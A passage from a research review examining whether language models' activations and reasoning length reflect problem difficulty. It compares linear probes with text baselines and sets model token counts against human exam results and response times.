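The forecast can still be useful. DyCon makes words associated with reconsidering, such as "wait", less likely when the probe predicts that little reasoning remains. On MATH-500, this cut QwQ-32B's token use by 22%, while accuracy went from 96.0% to 95.8%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 15 without suppression, 16 with DyCon and 10 when the same words were suppressed at a fixed strength. But fixed suppression also saved more tokens, 41% against DyCon's 16%, so the comparison doesn't show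 that the forecast identifies which problems need the extra thought.

To avoid this circularity, one could train the same kind of probe to predict the length of the shortest working that suffices for a correct answer, and compare its prediction with that of a probe trained on the length actually written. If the activations before the first token of a response to 2 plus 3 predicted almost no necessary working but several hundred tokens of actual working, they would contain an accurate estimate of what the sum requires, and something other than a wrong estimate would have to explain the extra length.

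## Human difficulty, model difficulty and text baselines

Testing whether a model's activations track difficulty requires labels based on something other than the length of its reasoning, such as exam results or its success rate.

### Probes trained on exam results

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to the pre-generation activations of 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. One dataset had 500 problems from the AMC, American school mathematics competitions, with human difficulty scores based on students' results. On held-out problems, the best probe's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with those scores. On GSM8K, the best probe reached only 0.58.

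The GSM8K labels come from language models' results on a public leaderboard, so Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. But the datasets also differ in their range of difficulty. AMC problems range from easy to very hard, while GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, and questions of similar difficulty are harder to rank. The leaderboard scores also come from other models, so they are a poor guide to what is difficult for the model under study. A third dataset, of competitive programming problems with human ratings, gave 0.81, which fits the conclusion, though those problems also vary widely in difficulty.

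Model size made little difference on the AMC problems. Lugoloobi and Russell described the trend with a power law,

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

where ρ is the probe's correlation, N is the number of parameters and α was 0.045. At that rate, doubling a model's size shrinks the gap to a perfect score by about 3%. Even a Qwen coding model with half a billion parameters reached 0.84, although it could presumably solve few of the problems. A model can evidently pick up whatever the probe reads without being able to find the solution, much as a teacher can often guess from the topic and phrasing that a problem is hard.

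Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, had similar success with DeepMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems whose difficulty labels they describe as human annotations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, the probe's average prediction rose from 2.7 on level-3 problems to 9.6 on level-9 problems. The probe also correctly predicted low difficulty for GSM8K problems, which were absent from the training data, but a probe that only detected stories about everyday quantities would give the same result.

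Lee and colleagues then looked for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, that push the probe's prediction up or down. In the last layer, they picked four "hard" heads that raise the prediction and four "easy" heads that lower it. Doubling the output of the hard heads and cutting that of the easy heads to a tenth raised the average prediction for level-3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8. An increase was nearly guaranteed, because they had chosen the heads for their effect on the probe's score.

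The more informative result is the change in behaviour, as responses to level-3 problems shrank from 809 tokens to 692. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model gives up sooner when it rates a problem as hard. Scaling eight heads so strongly may also have disturbed the model in other ways. Repeating the test on eight other heads could check this.

Lugoloobi and Russell's steering had the opposite effect on length. Steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "hard" lengthened its responses, and steering it towards "easy" shortened them and raised its accuracy. Some of that change came from preventing breakdowns. In their example, the unsteered model repeated one word until it ran out of tokens, and steering towards "easy" stopped the repetition. Neither Qwen model is a reasoning model, so these experiments provide little evidence about how a difficulty estimate affects when a reasoning model stops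 thinking.

### How far the words alone go

Neither study compared its probe with a text baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, training on 640 AMC problems and testing on 2,975. They also studied human and model difficulty on the same problems, which removes the mismatch between AMC and GSM8K.

One of their baselines sees only the number of words in the question. The other uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way of turning a text into numbers. In its basic form, each word in a question gets the weight

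weight = (number of times the word occurs in the question) · ln(N / n)

where N is the number of questions in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Among 640 problems, a word found in half of them gets a weight of 0.69 per occurrence, and a word found in only five gets 4.85. A ridge regression then learns how much each word adds to the predicted difficulty or takes away from it. The baseline drops very common words, treats "triangles" as "triangle" and ignores word order.

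The table gives Spearman correlations for an ordinary mathematics model and for GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings of reasoning effort.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: linear probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: question length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
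| Model's success rate: linear probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate: TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success rate: question length | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Question length barely predicts human difficulty, so the probe must rely on something else. A predictor that uses only the question's words achieves most of the probe's accuracy. Vocabulary indicates a problem's topic, and some topics are harder than others for school students. Much of the probe's success on human difficulty could therefore come from information about topic rather than about how to solve a particular problem.

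The probe still beats TF-IDF by 0.09 to 0.15, so the activations contain information about human difficulty that this baseline doesn't capture. Some of it may concern the work required. For example, TF-IDF represents "Find the sum of the digits of the square of 111" and "Find the square of the sum of the digits of 111" identically, but the first requires squaring 111 and the second only requires squaring 3. A probe that distinguished them would be responding to a real difference in difficulty.

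But a probe could also beat TF-IDF by detecting nested brackets, a formal style or a phrase typical of the last problems on an exam. These cues depend on how words and symbols are arranged, which TF-IDF ignores. The models' training data may also have included AMC problems along with their position on the exam, which is a good guide to difficulty.

A stronger text baseline would be of limited help, because the model has only the question's text and what it learned in training. A sufficiently powerful text predictor could therefore match any probe by estimating the difficulty properly. A more decisive test would be to rewrite the AMC problems in heavier notation and check whether the probe's prediction changes.

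### Predicting the model's own success

The probe's correlation with GPT-OSS-20B's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on the AMC problems rose from 60% to 84%. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes a model's chance of success harder to predict from its activations.

The baselines suggest that much of the fall comes from the labels. From low to high effort, the correlation fell by 40% for TF-IDF, 37% for question length and 31% for the probe. Neither baseline uses activations, so a change in how the model represents success can't explain their decline. Each success rate comes from only five answers, so as accuracy rises, more questions tie at five out of five and more of the remaining order is due to chance.

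The same coarseness makes human and model difficulty harder to compare, because five model answers give a rougher score for each problem than students' results, which are fairly precise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success rates come from 50 answers per question, and the probe predicted them better, at 0.64. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also a different model, so the number of answers may not be the only reason.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right. Averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, it rose slightly, from 0.848 to 0.855. About four-fifths of the average drop comes from AIME 2025. At high effort, the model failed only 2 of the 30 problems there, so the AUROC depends on how the probe ranked those two against the other 28.

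At high effort, a small non-linear network did better than the linear probe, averaging 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still present but encoded less linearly. But that gain also comes entirely from AIME 2025, since the network scored below the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K. The AMC problems are better evidence of a decline, because the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on them and TF-IDF's fell from 0.692 to 0.625.

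In a few settings a text baseline beat the probe:

- For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small ordinary model giving one answer per problem, question length scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. These are averages over the same three test sets, although the model solved no AIME 2025 problem in this setting, which leaves the AUROC for that set undefined.
- For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, TF-IDF scored 0.840 and the probe 0.765. The model solved 3 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC compares only 81 pairs, and the difference amounts to six of them.
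- For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competitive programming, TF-IDF apparently came out slightly ahead, with 0.83 to the probe's 0.81.

None of these overturns the main result, because the probes clearly beat both baselines on the large test sets. The programming result deserves more attention than the other two because it involves a reasoning model and 341 test problems.

Testing a probe on another dataset is a harder test, because cues specific to the training dataset should stop helping. A success probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on MATH for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.739 on MATH but 0.515 on GSM8K, close to chance. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, the probe trained on MATH scored 0.692 on GSM8K, slightly better than a probe trained on GSM8K. The probes therefore seem to use fairly general information in GPT-OSS-20B but mostly MATH-specific information in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

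The activations contain information specific to each model. At every effort level, the probe for success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. As effort rose, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

### Does length follow human difficulty?

Lugoloobi and colleagues plotted the length of GPT-OSS-20B's output on the AMC problems against human difficulty and against the model's success. Output got longer as human difficulty rose, and the increase was steeper at higher effort. They conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's likelihood of failure, since the model uses more tokens on problems people find hard even when it can solve them.

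But the same plots also show reasoning length rising as the model's success rate falls. Problems that are hard for people tend to be harder for the model too, so either kind of difficulty could produce both curves. Separating them requires comparing problems that differ in human difficulty but have the same model success rate, and vice versa.

Five answers per problem are too few for that matching. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, it has a 33% chance of getting all five answers right. Among problems with a perfect score, those that people find hard are more likely to be ones the model sometimes fails. Reasoning length could therefore rise with human difficulty within this group even if it depended only on the model's true failure rate. Statistical adjustment has the same problem, because it removes too little of the effect of whichever difficulty is measured less precisely.

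Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) came closer to the right comparison in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* by using a second model instead of people. They drew ten answers per question from two small reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is a further-trained version of the first. Then they took the questions that one model always answered correctly and split them by whether the other model did too. The table gives average response lengths in tokens.

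| | Both models always right | Only this model always right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,015 | 1,349 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 1,691 | 2,833 |
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 597 | 556 |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 2,323 | 3,126 |

In three of the four comparisons, the model wrote substantially more on questions that a related model sometimes failed, even though all its own sampled answers were correct on both sets. The fourth comparison showed a small difference in the other direction, which was not statistically significant. The model's own failure rate can't easily explain the 68% gap on MATH. Those problems probably take more steps, which lengthens the working of a model that succeeds and gives a weaker model more chances to make a mistake. With ten answers per question, some of the perfect scores could still be luck.

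Response length followed no consistent pattern on questions that a model always failed. DeepScaleR's responses were longer on MATH problems that both models always failed than on those that only it always failed, but on GSM8K they were shorter. Su and colleagues suggest that models can't detect differences in difficulty among problems beyond their ability. The study's 8,000-token limit may also have hidden differences in length, since DeepScaleR's incorrect MATH responses averaged 6,106 tokens.

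Failure and length can also be linked without any estimate of difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared attempts at the same problem and found that reasoning models use more tokens when they get it wrong than when they get it right. A higher failure rate can therefore raise the average length of attempts at a problem by itself, as with the textbook passages translated into Lean. The difference arises during the working, when some attempts go wrong, and a token limit adds to it by turning very long attempts into failures.

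### A national exam and a map test

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, along with the percentage of examinees who got each one wrong. These error rates contain very little noise because they come from hundreds of thousands of people. When models reasoned before answering, their output grew by about 102 tokens for each percentage point of human error, with a correlation of 0.59. At that rate, a problem that 80% of examinees missed would get about 6,100 more tokens than one that 20% missed. Reasoning improved accuracy most on moderately difficult problems, not on the hardest ones, which tended to get the longest responses.

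Human error predicted the models' accuracy less well than it predicted the length of their reasoning. Across the problems, it accounted for 18% of the variance in average accuracy with reasoning, a correlation of about 0.42 in size. If human difficulty were related to length only through the models' own failures, and all the relations were linear, its correlation with length could not exceed 0.42. The actual correlation was 0.59, which points to another connection, probably the number of steps a problem takes. The argument is only suggestive, because several models solved nearly everything, and accuracy can't fall in proportion to difficulty when it is close to 100%.

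Results for a single strong model could make the case more firmly. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting solved all but two of the problems (99.4%) and averaged 6,913 tokens, so its measured failure rate is almost the same for easy and hard problems. If its length rises with human error as steeply as the overall trend, failures can't explain the increase.

In mathematics, wording and notation may still affect how long models think. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) uses questions whose text hardly varies. Each includes a map of a road junction and a street photograph taken there, and the task is to choose which labelled direction the camera faced. Shin and colleagues timed people on 200 questions and sorted the questions into three groups by median response time.

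Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning got longer from the fastest group to the slowest. Prompt length and mathematical notation can't account for this, and the number of options was similar in all three groups. But Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% to 65% to 50% across the groups, so the length of its reasoning could reflect either human or model difficulty. It is also unclear what that length measures, because Kambhampati and colleagues note that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't show its models' actual reasoning. The visible text may be only part of what Gemini produced or a summary of it.

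The angles at three-way junctions could separate human difficulty from model difficulty. Gemini got 59% right at junctions with nearly even angles, compared with 73% at junctions where one road runs straight through. People took about 15 seconds at both kinds. If Gemini reasons for longer at the even junctions, its reasoning length there follows its own difficulty rather than human response time.

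Training can also weaken the link between reasoning length and difficulty, even as it improves accuracy. After Shin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the task, its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 43.9%, but its reasoning became short and nearly the same length in all three groups.

### Tokens and human thinking time

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people's response times with the length of models' reasoning in four reasoning domains. The length of a model's reasoning predicted both how long people took on different items within a task and which tasks took them longer overall. The researchers conclude that reasoning models mirror core features of problem and task complexity for people.

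*PNAS*, which published the study, also printed two critical replies, and Kambhampati and colleagues cite both in arguing against treating length as effort. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) titled their reply *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. Hu (2026) asks in the title of the other reply whether thinking traces are a "cognitive cost or performative scaffolding".

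Tokens and seconds could correlate for several reasons. Both may increase with the number of steps a problem takes, even if people and models carry out different steps. Both may also increase with the amount of text. In the study of abductive reasoning, people took longer on longer items, so reading time alone could produce a good part of a raw correlation. This risk is greater in the comparison across tasks, because tasks differ in format and length as well as difficulty. Partial correlations within each task, controlling for item length, would be more convincing.

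Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort levels and found that the match between reasoning length and human reaction times did not depend on the level. Higher effort may lengthen the reasoning on every item by about the same proportion, which would leave the relative lengths unchanged. If so, it would be hard to maintain that extra thinking brings a model closer to human deliberation.

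The result also seems to conflict with the AMC plots of Lugoloobi and colleagues, where the link between length and human difficulty grew stronger as effort increased. But the two studies used different tasks and human measures, and a problem that many students get wrong isn't necessarily one they think about for long, because on an exam they can quickly guess or skip a hard problem.

In Wang's comparison of repeated attempts, people and all five reasoning models took longer on harder problems. On a given problem, however, people spent less time when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while the models spent more. Wang's title attributes this difference to people disengaging. A person who sees no way forward can save time by giving up, but a model whose training reward ignores length gains no reward by stopping early.
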